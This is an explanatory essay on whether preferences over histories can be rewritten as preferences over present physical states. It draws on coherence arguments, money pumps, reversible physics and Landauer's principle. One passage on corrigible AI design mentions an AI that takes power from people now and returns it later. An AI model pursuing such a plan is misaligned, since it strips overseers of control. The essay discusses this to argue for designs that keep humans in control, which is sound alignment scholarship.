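# Does the complete physical present encode the past? Preferences over states and preferences over histories

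## States, histories and why the difference matters

A state preference ranks outcomes only by how the world is at one chosen time. A history preference may also depend on what happened on the way there. Someone who wants to own a house at sixty has a state preference, because buying it, inheriting it or winning it in a raffle would satisfy her equally well. If she instead wants to have built the house herself, she has a history preference, and an identical house built by a contractor would not satisfy her. Much of the theory of rational agency depends on which kind of preference an agent has, where an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program.

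The phrase "how the world is" can cover more or less detail. The microstate of a system is its complete physical condition at one time. For the house and its owner, that means the exact condition of every particle in the timber, the mortar and the owner's brain. Nobody has ever known the microstate of even a single brick. A macrostate is a set of microstates that an observer treats as the same or that fit the same description. "A three-bedroom house in good repair, with no mortgage" describes a macrostate that includes an enormous number of microstates. The grouping depends on the observer, since a surveyor distinguishes between houses that a postman treats as alike. A history is the whole sequence of states that a system passes through up to a given time, such as the empty plot, the trench, the walls and then the roof. It is sometimes called a "trajectory" or a "universe-history".

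Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ stand for the states of the world at successive times, where sₙ is the state at the time that matters. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. A state preference has a utility function of the form u(sₙ), and a history preference has one of the form U(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ). Every state preference is trivially a history preference, one that depends only on sₙ. It is much less obvious whether every history preference is also a state preference.

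### The round trip

The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It starts with a set of mutually exclusive outcomes and considers how an agent ranks lotteries over them, a lottery being an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. Four axioms constrain the ranking:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
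- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The theorem doesn't specify what an "outcome" is, so it could be a state of the world or a whole history.

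The usual reason given for obeying the axioms is that agents who do not act as if maximizing expected utility end up worse off by their own standards. Arguments for this claim are called coherence arguments. Many of them construct a money pump, a series of trades, each attractive to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start minus some money.

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, discusses a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* and credits the original argument to Steve Omohundro. In Yudkowsky's version, the traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. After three taxi rides, the traveller is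 back in San Francisco with $150 less and might make the same trip again.

If only the present city and the money matter, no utility function fits this behaviour. Suppose the traveller could have stayed put at each stop and values $50 at the same positive amount c everywhere. Paying for the ride to San Jose then shows that San Jose has at least c more utility than San Francisco. By the same reasoning, Berkeley has at least c more than San Jose, and San Francisco at least c more than Berkeley. Together, these inequalities imply that San Francisco has at least 3c more utility than itself, which is impossible because c is positive.

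Something similar can happen with risk. In experiments on the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning cut to a tenth, so no utility function over the prizes accounts for both preferences. Arbital describes how this pair of preferences can cost a person money. A switch determines which of the two gambles in the second choice the person will get, and the person pays a cent to move it to the $5 million gamble. Then a ten-sided die comes up nine, which leaves a choice between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and the person pays another cent to move the switch back.

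### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky predicts from cases like these that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent. Incoherence shows up as waste, such as money spent on circular taxi rides. Any strong and general improvement process, whether training, natural selection or the agent's own self-correction, tends to remove waste when an easy alternative is in plain view. If an incoherence is simple enough for a human to predict, a very capable agent can easily find and remove it. So people should not expect to be able to name in advance a particular way in which such an agent will act incoherently.

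The claim is only about how agents look to human observers, because perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. Yudkowsky also allows that an incoherence might persist if it causes the agent no loss, or if the agent gets its power from running fixed algorithms with huge amounts of computing and cannot modify itself.

The taxi example contains the qualification that matters more for the difference between states and histories. The trip is a pure loss only because, as Arbital notes in a parenthesis, the traveller's location at the end "was unchanged". That compares the state at the end with the state at the start and gives the journey no weight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the same step in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). He takes another of Yudkowsky's examples, a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another,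 and supposes that this customer doesn't care about pizza and simply enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. The customer behaves exactly as before but is now buying cheap entertainment. Such cases are common in real life. People who buy a return ticket, for example, end up back at home with less money. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, imagines an airline boasting to a passenger that it has money-pumped them, and the passenger not being worried.

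Ngo makes the ambiguity explicit with two definitions of coherent behaviour. In the first, outcomes are snapshots of the universe at an instant. Each snapshot has a fixed value, and a coherent agent always picks the action with the best expected value from its current state, using the past only as evidence about the present and future. The circular traveller fails this test, provided the two moments in San Francisco count as the same state. In the second, outcomes are complete courses of events, and the traveller passes because the round trip is what they wanted. In a later note, Ngo expressed doubt that these two definitions are useful but stood by the broad thrust of the argument.

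### Shah's construction

Once histories count as outcomes, the traveller is no special case. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every possible pattern of behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories. Take an agent's policy, meaning the full rule that fixes what the agent does after any given history. For each history h and action a, define

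U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and any departure lowers the total, so the policy is optimal no matter which policy was chosen. Under this construction, the traveller who takes all three taxi rides scores 3, one point per ride, while a traveller who skips the first ride scores at most 2. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) states the same result in terms of evidence, noting that whatever an observer has seen an agent do, the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

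Shah gives deliberately silly examples, including a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both maximize expected utility in the sense just defined. Nobody can exploit either of them, and neither seems to want anything. Yet coherence arguments had seemed to show that a very capable agent would be recognizably goal-directed, steering the world toward some result and gathering the means to do so.

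The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is still true, and it is useful because it tells an agent that already has preferences over outcomes how to act on them under uncertainty. But most of its axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who watches one agent live through one course of events sees only the history that happened, not lotteries. Ranking that history above all the others satisfies everything the axioms then require. Shah therefore concludes only that intelligence alone does not imply goals. People may well build goal-directed machines, and Shah expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually behave like one. But these are claims about engineering and about simple utility functions, and they don't follow from any coherence theorem.

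### What hangs on the choice

Coherence arguments therefore constrain behaviour only if something limits the preferences an agent may have. The obvious limit is to allow only preferences over states. Under that limit, the circular traveller again counts as incoherent, provided the states are coarse enough. Ngo observes that no coherence theorem imposes this limit, so it needs a separate justification.

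The restriction also appears to exclude many things people ordinarily want. Ngo gives the example of an author who hopes to write a book so timeless that at least one person will read it in every year of the next thousand. Another example, which Ngo takes from Shah, is a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Much of ordinary morality has the same form. A person who will not break a promise usually cares about the act of breaking it, whatever state it leads to.

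The difference matters in practice for designing corrigible AI systems, which let people switch them off or change their goals. Such a system might aim for humans to remain in control, or for humans to ultimately wind up in control. A plan to take power from people now and return it much later would satisfy the second aim but violate the first. Byrnes argues that "remaining in control" cannot be turned into a ranking of states at some distant date, and that designers who want corrigible systems should therefore give them some preferences that are not about future states.

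### The equivalence claim

All of this assumes that state preferences and history preferences are different. The equivalence claim is that every history preference is also a preference over present microstates, which would make that assumption false. In the notation above, this means that for every utility function U over histories there is a utility function u over states such that u(sₙ) = U(s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) for every history that could occur. Such a u exists exactly when no two possible histories that the agent ranks differently end in the same microstate.

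The thesis would be plainly false if it were about macrostates. "A three-bedroom house in good repair, with no mortgage" is true of the house whether the owner built it or bought it. The equivalence claim seems plausible for microstates because we think a complete description of the present would always contain some difference between a world where the owner laid the bricks and one where a contractor did. If it does, then wanting to have built the house, or to have gone round in a circle, is wanting the present to be a certain way.

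There are three places where that difference might be found:

- **The laws of physics.** Under a one-to-one law, different microstates always have different successors, so the present fixes the past. In a closed system, one that nothing outside acts on, the exact state of every particle today would then settle who laid the bricks, even if every document had burned and every witness had died.
- **Records in the environment.** A record is a present feature from which a past event can be inferred with high reliability. A building permit is one, and so are dated photographs and the marks of a particular trowel.
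- **The agent's own memory.** The owner remembers mixing the mortar. The traveller, back in San Francisco, remembers the road.

These are separate claims about the world, and any of them could fail while the others held. For example, a well-kept archive could exist even if the laws of physics erased information, and an agent could have no memory and no surviving records even if the laws erased nothing. One-to-one laws would preserve every event, but in a form that no one could read in practice. Records are readable but incomplete. Memory holds only what the agent noticed and has not forgotten or distorted, but it is the only store of the past that the agent carries with it.

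The idea entered the debate about coherent agents as a side issue. Ngo mentioned the reversibility of physical law in a footnote, as a technical objection a reader might raise to the example of the thousand-year book, and discussed the traveller's memories separately in the main text. Two years later, all three versions of the idea appeared in the comments under *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. One commenter suggested that reversible physics would let a ranking of states serve as a ranking of histories. Another imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens, and added that the actual world is full of records too. A third asked how far a preference over trajectories can be distinguished from a preference over future states that include a memory of the trajectory. Neither Ngo nor Byrnes disputed the physics, but both set it aside as irrelevant to predicting what an advanced AI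 would do.

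## The view that reversible laws turn every history preference into a state preference

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could carry out any calculation. Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, and that it would see the past as plainly as the future. The equivalence claim relies on the part about the past, that the exact present is enough to work out all of it, though people usually quote the passage for the part about prediction.

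*Reversible Agents*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1992), gives a modern version. The known laws of physics are approximately reversible and deterministic, so in principle the exact state of the universe at one moment determines its state at any other. If a system could be in any of ten states now, there are also exactly ten states it could have been in yesterday. Byrnes infers that a ranking of the states the world might be in at midnight on January 1, 2050 is equivalent to a ranking of the histories that lead up to that midnight. This follows mathematically if the laws are exactly reversible and deterministic, but whether they are is a question for physicists.

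### Three properties of laws

The word "reversible" covers several properties, and the argument needs only one of them.

A law is deterministic if every microstate has exactly one successor. It is one-to-one if no two microstates share a successor. It is symmetric under time reversal if a film of any process it allows, run backwards, also shows a process it allows. Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus (1990), in *Invertible Cellular Automata*, warn against confusing time-reversal symmetry with being one-to-one. Symmetry is the stronger property, because it also requires an operation that turns the backward law into the forward one. In classical mechanics, that operation reverses the momentum of every particle.

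Conway's Game of Life is deterministic but not one-to-one. Each cell in its square grid is either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules fully determine the next board. But a board with one live cell becomes empty, as does a board with two live cells far apart, and an empty board stays empty. The earlier board therefore can't be recovered from the empty one, and a ranking of later boards can't express a preference for there having been a live cell. Life also has boards with no predecessor, called Gardens of Eden. On a finite grid, such boards exist exactly when two boards share a successor, because only then are there fewer distinct successors than boards.

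The present state can determine the past even when the laws are not symmetric under time reversal. For example, a charged particle in a fixed magnetic field always circles in the same direction, say clockwise. A film of it run backwards shows it circling anticlockwise, which never happens in that field. Its present position and velocity still determine everywhere it has been.

Determinism is unnecessary too. Suppose a microstate sometimes has several possible successors, one of which occurs at random, but no two microstates can lead to the same successor. Histories can then branch but never merge, so the present microstate determines the whole past even when it doesn't determine the future.

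### The derivation

The argument is simplest for a law that is both deterministic and one-to-one. Let f be the function that carries each microstate at time 0 to the microstate it becomes at time T. Because f is one-to-one, a microstate x at time T comes from exactly one microstate at time 0, and running the law forward from there produces exactly one history. Call that history H(x). Now take any utility function U over histories and define

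u(x) = U(H(x)).

Suppose history g ends in microstate x and history h ends in microstate y. Then u(x) = U(g) and u(y) = U(h), so u ranks x above y exactly when U ranks g above h. A gamble with a 30% chance of g and a 70% chance of h is also a gamble with a 30% chance of ending in x and a 70% chance of ending in y, and its expected utility is the same under U and u. An agent that maximizes u therefore makes the same choices as one that maximizes U. If there are microstates that no history reaches, u can take any value there.

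The construction works for any U, whether it represents the wish to have built one's own house or is Shah's utility function that rewards a robot for twitching. For the house, u gives a high value to exactly those microstates that lead back to the owner laying the bricks when the laws are run backwards, and a low value to those that lead back to a contractor.

Without a one-to-one law the construction can fail, because u(x) might have to equal two different utilities at once.

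The derivation works for any time T, not only the final one. Under a deterministic one-to-one law, the microstate at any moment fixes the whole history, so a ranking of histories can also be written as a ranking of microstates at the start or at any time in between.

### A lamp and its heat

A world with only two bits can illustrate the derivation. One bit is a lamp, lit or dark. The other is a heat bit, which is 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold. At each step the law swaps the two bits.

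| Before | After |
|---|---|
| lamp lit, heat 0 | lamp dark, heat 1 |
| lamp dark, heat 0 | lamp dark, heat 0 |
| lamp lit, heat 1 | lamp lit, heat 1 |
| lamp dark, heat 1 | lamp lit, heat 0 |

The four entries on the right are all different, so the law is one-to-one. If the room starts cold, only the top two rows apply. In both, the lamp is dark after one step, and the heat bit shows whether it was lit before. Someone who wants the lamp to have been lit has a history preference, with U = 1 for the history in the first row and U = 0 for the history in the second. The matching state preference gives u = 1 to "lamp dark, heat 1" and u = 0 to "lamp dark, heat 0".

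Someone who sees only a dark lamp can't tell whether it was lit before, just as a player looking at an empty board in Life can't tell what preceded it. The rule for the lamp alone is many-to-one, since lit becomes dark and dark stays dark. This is a result of coarse-graining, because the macrostate "lamp dark" contains two microstates with different pasts, which the underlying law keeps distinct.

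The room must start cold because the swap can darken the lamp only if the heat bit is 0. In a warm room, a lit lamp stays lit. The example also shows why a state preference has to refer to one chosen time. A second swap lights the lamp again and a third darkens it, so "lamp dark, heat 1" recurs at step three, when the lamp has been lit twice. The microstate therefore fixes the past only together with the date. This problem is less likely in real rooms, because a lamp's heat spreads through an enormous number of molecules and does not come back to relight it. Most real rooms also contain a clock, so their microstate includes a record of the time.

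### A Rubik's cube and the person turning it

In the worlds described so far, nobody makes choices, and the law is a single function f that carries each state to the next. Models of decision-making usually have a different form. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, for instance, the next state depends on both the current state and an action, so there is a separate function for each action. Every one of these functions can be one-to-one even when the current state doesn't determine the past.

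Any quarter turn of a Rubik's cube's face can be undone by a quarter turn the other way, so each action is a one-to-one function on the cube's positions. But a solved cube ends up solved both after four quarter turns of the top face in the same direction and after being left alone, so a player who wants to have made those four turns cannot express that wish as a ranking of cube positions. Such overlaps are common. The cube has 12 possible quarter turns and about 43 quintillion positions. There are about 320 quintillion different sequences of 19 turns, so a great many of them must end in the same position as another.

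The past is recoverable only if the new state determines both the old state and the action. The state of the cube alone doesn't determine them, but the state of the cube and a notebook together does, provided the player writes down every turn and never tears out a page.

The notebook is necessary only because the model leaves out the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent inside the environment it acts on, treats the agent as one more physical system, with parts that other things can modify. The cube is then part of a larger system that includes the player, the air in the room and whatever else acts on them. If this larger system is closed and its law is one-to-one, two histories that differed at any moment can never arrive at the same microstate. A player who turned the top face four times and one who sat still may both be looking at a solved cube, but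 something else must differ, perhaps a memory, slight wear on the plastic or a little extra warmth in the air.

The equivalence claim holds for choices only if the chooser is inside the system and the action leaves a trace there. If the system is closed and its law is one-to-one, the action must leave a trace. If the chooser is outside the system, like a ghost that turns the cube and then goes away, the trace is an extra assumption, which is false for a cube with no notebook to record the turns.

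### Where an erased memory goes

Erasing a memory seems to break this guarantee. The player might forget the turns, or a robot player might wipe its memory chip. If wiping sets the chip to 1 whether it held 0 or 1 before, two possible states have become one, which appears to violate a one-to-one law.

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, the physicist Rolf Landauer (1961) modelled a one-bit memory as a particle that can sit in either of two valleys with a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. The task is to leave the particle on the right, wherever it started. If someone knows where it is, this need not use up any energy. A particle already on the right can stay there, and one on the left can be pushed over the hill, with the energy of the push recovered on the way down. But these are two different procedures, and a computer normally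 applies the same procedure whatever the data.

Without friction, no single push, however it varies in time, can bring the particle to rest in the right-hand valley from both starting points. Landauer proves this by reversing the motion in time. The particle would then start at rest in the right-hand valley, under one fixed sequence of forces, and would have to end up in the left valley in one case and the right valley in the other. Mechanics is deterministic, so one starting condition cannot have two outcomes. With friction, a strong, slow push brings the particle to rest on the right from either side. But friction is the particle's interaction with a vast number of other particles, and the difference between the two starting points passes to them.

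Landauer calculated that resetting a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 lowers the memory's entropy by 0.6931k, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The reset halves the number of states the memory could be in, and entropy measures the logarithm of that number. The entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses, normally as 0.6931kT of heat at absolute temperature T, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Landauer also noted that the two starting states need not merge completely at the moment of the reset. A memory that was already at 1 may differ slightly for a while from one that had to be switched to 1, provided such differences do not build up.

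The chip corresponds to the lamp in the earlier example, and its surroundings correspond to the heat bit. Engineers deliberately design computers to discard information about their past. Landauer observed that the heat loss serves to standardize signals and make them independent of their exact history. In general, therefore, a preference about what a computer did can't be translated into a preference about the contents of its memory alone, because the translation needs both the memory and its surroundings.

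Landauer thought that a computer which never discarded anything would be too cluttered to be useful. Charles Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to avoid the clutter. Bennett's machine logs every operation on an extra tape, so that its current state and the last log entry determine its previous state. When it has finished, it copies the answer onto a blank tape and then runs the computation backwards, which clears the log entry by entry. This leaves the original input, the answer and an empty log.

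The empty log matters for the equivalence claim because the machine's past is still fully determined. Anyone with the final tapes and the machine's rules could recompute every step from the input. A present can therefore fix the past without containing anything like a record of it. Hanson describes a robot that uses the same method. It searches a maze for food, remembering each wall it touches, then retraces its path and undoes each measurement as it goes. Back at the start, it knows that it has eaten but not where. Keeping that knowledge uses up memory. If the walls have moved unpredictably, the robot cannot simply undo its measurements of the old ones, and erasing them will produce entropy.

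Bennett returned to forgetting when he discussed Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a small door. Such sorting would lower the entropy of the gas without any work, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Many physicists thought the demon had to dissipate energy when it measured the molecules. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, argued that it need not if it starts with a blank memory. In a version with a single molecule, the demon slides a partition into a box, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push a piston back across the box. This yields 0.6931kT of work. The gas then fills the box as before, and only the demon's memory records where the molecule had been. To begin again, the demon must clear that memory, which takes at least as much work as it gained and releases heat. The information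 about the molecule is then in neither the gas nor the demon, but in the surroundings that absorbed the heat.

An online notebook entry, *Landauer's Principle* (2016), calls this result "somewhat disputed", though it also cites an experimental test from 2012. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011), Bennett answers several critics, including the philosophers John Earman and John Norton. They had described a demon that runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each routine is reversible, and neither seems to need to dissipate heat. Bennett replies that both routines finish by returning to the same first instruction, so the program as a whole is many-to-one at that point. The Rubik's cube is similar, because every move is reversible but different routes can lead to the same arrangement.

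Bennett grants more to another of their objections, that Landauer's principle is not independent of the second law and so may add nothing to the case against Maxwell's demon. The equivalence claim can survive even if the critics are right, since it does not depend on the minimum amount of heat. It needs only the logical point that if a whole system never merges two states but part of it does, the difference must be in the rest. Landauer's argument is not evidence that the laws are one-to-one, because he assumed from the start that the laws of mechanics are. Measuring the heat from an erased bit also does not recover the bit's value.

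### Choices and initial microstates

If the chooser is inside a closed system whose law is deterministic as well as one-to-one, each initial microstate leads to a single history, and that history includes everything the chooser thinks and does. A history in which the player turns the cube and one in which the player leaves it alone must therefore differ in microstate at every time before the decision. The difference might be tiny, perhaps the positions of a few ions in a nerve cell, and both initial microstates may belong to the macrostate "a person looking at a solved cube".

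This removes the difficulty with the cube, since no two different sequences of moves begin from the same microstate. But it departs somewhat from the ordinary idea of a choice as selecting among several futures that are all open to us. In a closed deterministic world, the present macrostate is compatible with many futures, but the microstate has only one. Comparing turning the cube with leaving it alone therefore means comparing two worlds whose pasts already differed in some detail. A ranking of the player's options is then a ranking of initial microstates, as the derivation allowed.

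### Reversible automata as model worlds

Researchers can study these questions in cellular automata, which can be small enough to simulate. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. As Toffoli and Margolus recount, Toffoli proved in 1976 that some one-to-one automata can perform every possible computation. The few examples known before then were very simple, and the computer scientist Arthur Burks had conjectured that no one-to-one automaton could do this. Toffoli's proof means that a one-to-one law does not prevent a world from containing computers, or any agent that a computer could run.

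Alex Altair (2022), in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, urges AI safety researchers to use such worlds more. Several of them had already used the Game of Life to study agency and optimization, partly because any agent in it is automatically part of its environment. But objects in Life often disappear, which physical objects do not do. Altair suggests reversible alternatives such as Critters, because our universe seems to follow a reversible rule, at least to an extremely good approximation. In one of Altair's examples, two moving patterns collide in a reversible automaton, and at least some live cells must eventually leave the area, carrying a trace of the collision. If none did, the area would behave like a finite board that never returned to its original state, which is impossible under a reversible rule.

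In the comments, Altair argued that this looping makes long-term optimization impossible in a finite reversible world, because the world visits all the states it can reach equally often. A commenter objected that the reachable states depend on the starting state, so an optimizer that can choose among starting states can still affect the long run. Both points hold in the lamp world. The lamp is always lit if the world starts from "lamp lit, heat 1", but if it starts from "lamp lit, heat 0", the lamp is lit exactly half the time forever, and nothing that happens along the way can increase that share.

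Toffoli and Margolus tell a story about a hobbyist who buys a reversible automaton called SPRIZE and starts it from a random blob. A long caterpillar eventually crawls out. To find out where it came from, the hobbyist runs a second file on the disk, which contains the inverse rule, and the caterpillar crawls backwards and dissolves into the blob. Toffoli and Margolus ask what use it would be to know that SPRIZE was invertible if the second file were missing. The derivation of u leaves an agent in that position, because it proves that a ranking of present microstates exists but gives no practical way to compute it.

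## The view that the agent's own memory makes every state new

An agent can remember its past even if it cannot calculate it by running the laws of physics backwards. The circular traveller, back in San Francisco, remembers the trip. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo argues that because of this memory, the traveller never returns to the same state.

The traveller starts in state F and ends the trip in a different state, F′. The sun has moved, and the traveller is slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and at the very least has new memories. The last taxi ride was therefore a choice between staying in Berkeley and reaching F′, since F was no longer available. The earlier inequalities now imply that F′ has at least 3c more utility than F, which is consistent. Ngo concludes that no series of choices can reveal incoherent preferences over such states, because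 every choice is between outcomes that were never available before.

Memory matters more here than age or the position of the sun. Suppose that, apart from the traveller's location and money, only a clock changed. At three o'clock, a traveller who took three rides and one who never left would both be in San Francisco, but the first would have $150 less. If they like money and care only about how things are at three o'clock, the rides were a waste, even though no state occurred twice. To justify the rides, something besides the money must differ at three o'clock between having travelled and having stayed. The equivalence claim also requires such a difference, so it isn't enough for each history to keep reaching new states.

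### Three cities and 1,024 routes

Suppose that at each of ten steps the traveller either stays put or takes a taxi to the next city on the circle. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes, but only three cities to end in. Of these routes, 341 end in San Francisco, 341 in San Jose, and 342 in Berkeley.

Counting money as part of the state distinguishes some routes, but not all. The number of rides, from zero to ten, fixes both the total fare and the final city, so there are only eleven combinations of city and money. The traveller can spread five rides over ten steps in 252 ways, and all of them end in Berkeley with $250 less. If the traveller remembers every decision, all 1,024 routes end in different states, and any utility function over routes can be rewritten as one over final memories. The memory records the route, as the notebook beside the Rubik's cube records the moves. It needs one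 bit per step, so a traveller with room for only ten bits could no longer distinguish every route at step eleven.

### Why memory belongs in the state

Researchers often model an agent that sees only part of its world as a partially observable Markov decision process, and they usually leave the agent's memories out of the state. Ngo includes memories because gathering information would otherwise look incoherent. Suppose the traveller expects San Jose to be worse than San Francisco but pays to go there and check, finds that it is worse, and pays to come back. If the state is only a city and a sum of money, the traveller has paid twice to end up back in San Francisco. If the state also includes memory, the traveller has gained information, and even a few bits can be very valuable.

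Treating the agent's beliefs as the state also gives this result. Ngo prefers a model that keeps the agent inside the world, partly because it then makes more sense to ask what happens after the agent dies.

This is a good reason to count memories that affect what the agent can do next, but a weaker reason to count all of them. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, though strictly the second offer leads to a new state, in which they have an ice cream and remember refusing one. Ngo observes that people ignore such differences, as they ignore the exact pattern of static on a television screen, but that no coherence axiom requires an agent to do so.

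Ignoring them also has a practical use. Marcus Hutter's *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) studies how an agent can reduce its whole history to a useful state. The entire history always contains enough information, but an agent that uses it as the state can hardly learn anything. Hutter's *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) explains that no history ever repeats, so the agent can't learn what tends to follow a state by counting its visits to that state. Similarly, a traveller who treats each arrival in San Francisco as entirely new has no earlier arrivals to learn from.

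A learner therefore has to group histories together, and it is hard to know in advance which details it can drop. Hutter treats the current board as enough in chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes. Tiny visual details that a driver can ignore can matter a great deal to someone buying a painting, because the price depends on whether it is an original or a copy. Only a state that keeps everything would capture every feature that might be interesting, but it would not summarize the history.

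### Do money pumps assume that agents forget?

In the comments under *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Shah sketches a theorem about money pumps. An agent has a price for switching from any world to any other. If no loop of switches loses it money overall, then an agent that pays to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, must demand payment to go back to the first. Shah notes that the theorem assumes the prices don't change with time. If a "world" includes the agent's memories, the theorem is still true, but an agent that remembers its switches could never complete the loop.

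Money pumps don't depend on the agent forgetting, and an example in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows why. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean sells the academic three swaps in a row for $20 each, after which the academic has the original contract again and $60 less.

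An academic who sees the whole series coming would stop after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore designs another series, which works even on someone who knows every offer in advance. With the dean's contracts, it goes like this:

1. The academic can pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the negotiation, or go on.
2. The academic can take the associate professorship and end the negotiation, or go on.
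3. The academic chooses between the assistant professorship and the full one.

At the third step, the academic would take the assistant professorship. Continuing at the second step would therefore lead to the assistant professorship, so the academic would choose the associate professorship there, which is better. Continuing at the first step would then lead to the associate professorship, and the full professorship is better even at a cost of $20. So the academic pays $20 for a contract that someone who declined every change would have got for free.

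This reasoning relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. A decision tree is a diagram of all the choices an agent might face and where each leads. Under the principle, whether an option is rational at some point in the tree depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. So at the third step, the academic can't reject the assistant professorship merely because of an earlier plan to decline everything.

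*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, takes separability to mean that agents have no memory. Its example is someone choosing pizza toppings who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person could look at the whole decision tree, pick an ending in which nobody has exploited them, and stick to the plan.

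But separability is a norm about which facts may count as reasons, so an agent can satisfy it while remembering everything. The academic could keep a diary of the whole negotiation and use it only to work out which contracts are still available and what each choice will lead to. An agent without memory would satisfy separability automatically, since it couldn't tell apart two situations with the same future, but Gustafsson assumes that the agent knows all its own earlier choices.

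The LessWrong question raises a real issue, because some ways of escaping a money pump need memory. *There are no coherence theorems* describes someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with a dollar more or less. Such a person might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. To prevent this, Thornley proposes a rule of never choosing an option that you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. Someone who follows the rule and remembers giving up the egg will refuse the second swap. Refusing doesn't conflict with their preferences, since they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

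In a forum reply to a proposal of this kind, Gustafsson wrote that the objection was never that agents have bad memories. By the time of the second swap, the original egg is no longer available, and having once been able to keep it gives the agent no reason to refuse the cheaper one. Both sides assume that the agent remembers the egg.

Separability doesn't rule out preferences over histories either. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about, so it can include past events. One of his examples, adapted from the economist Mark Machina, is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson finds this plausible because Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different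 outcome from her getting it unfairly, even if she enjoys it just as much.

He thinks it is unreasonable to care, for its own sake, about having stuck to a plan or avoided a money pump. Once a better option has gone, he argues, its loss is a sunk cost. Some limit on what an agent can reasonably care about is needed, because otherwise a fine enough description of the outcomes could make any sequence of choices rational. But his limit rests on a view about which concerns are reasonable, and an agent's having a perfect memory doesn't determine where the limit should be.

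### Acting on memory and caring about memory

An agent's past can affect its behaviour only through what is present now, in particular its memory. This is true of any physical agent, since an event that has left no trace can't affect what the agent does. It doesn't follow that the agent's preferences are only about its present memory.

A parent whose child lives abroad can respond only to the letters and calls that arrive, but cares about the child's health, not just the letters. Preferences about the past can work the same way. Let m be the agent's memory and h its history. An agent with a utility function U over histories chooses the action with the highest expected value of U(h), given m. Its choice depends on m even though its preferences are about h.

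The philosopher Tom Dougherty points out that preferences about the past can guide action even though nobody can change the past. When we are unsure how something went, we may want to insure against its having gone badly. For example, a musician who can't remember whether they left out a verse last night might buy a bet that pays compensation if they did. Their present memory is the same in either case, so they must be insuring against what may have happened on stage.

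### Time-slice rationality

Some philosophers hold that rationality depends only on the present. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* treats a time-slice, a person at a single moment, as the basic unit of rationality. On this view, past beliefs affect what someone ought to believe now only insofar as they have affected that person's present mental state. A person's views about their own past or future beliefs also have no more authority than their views about other people's beliefs. Sarah Moss defended a related view in 2015.

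One of Hedden's examples is Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times between breakfast and tea without learning anything new. Hedden compares him with a conference of physicists who disagree reasonably because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, they ought to agree. On Hedden's account, Frank's only mistake is holding different views on the same evidence, and disagreeing with his earlier self is not a further mistake.

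Hedden supports the view with an imaginary teleporter that destroys a person in New York and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. To know what each copy ought to believe, we need to know its evidence, but not whether it is the same person who entered the machine.

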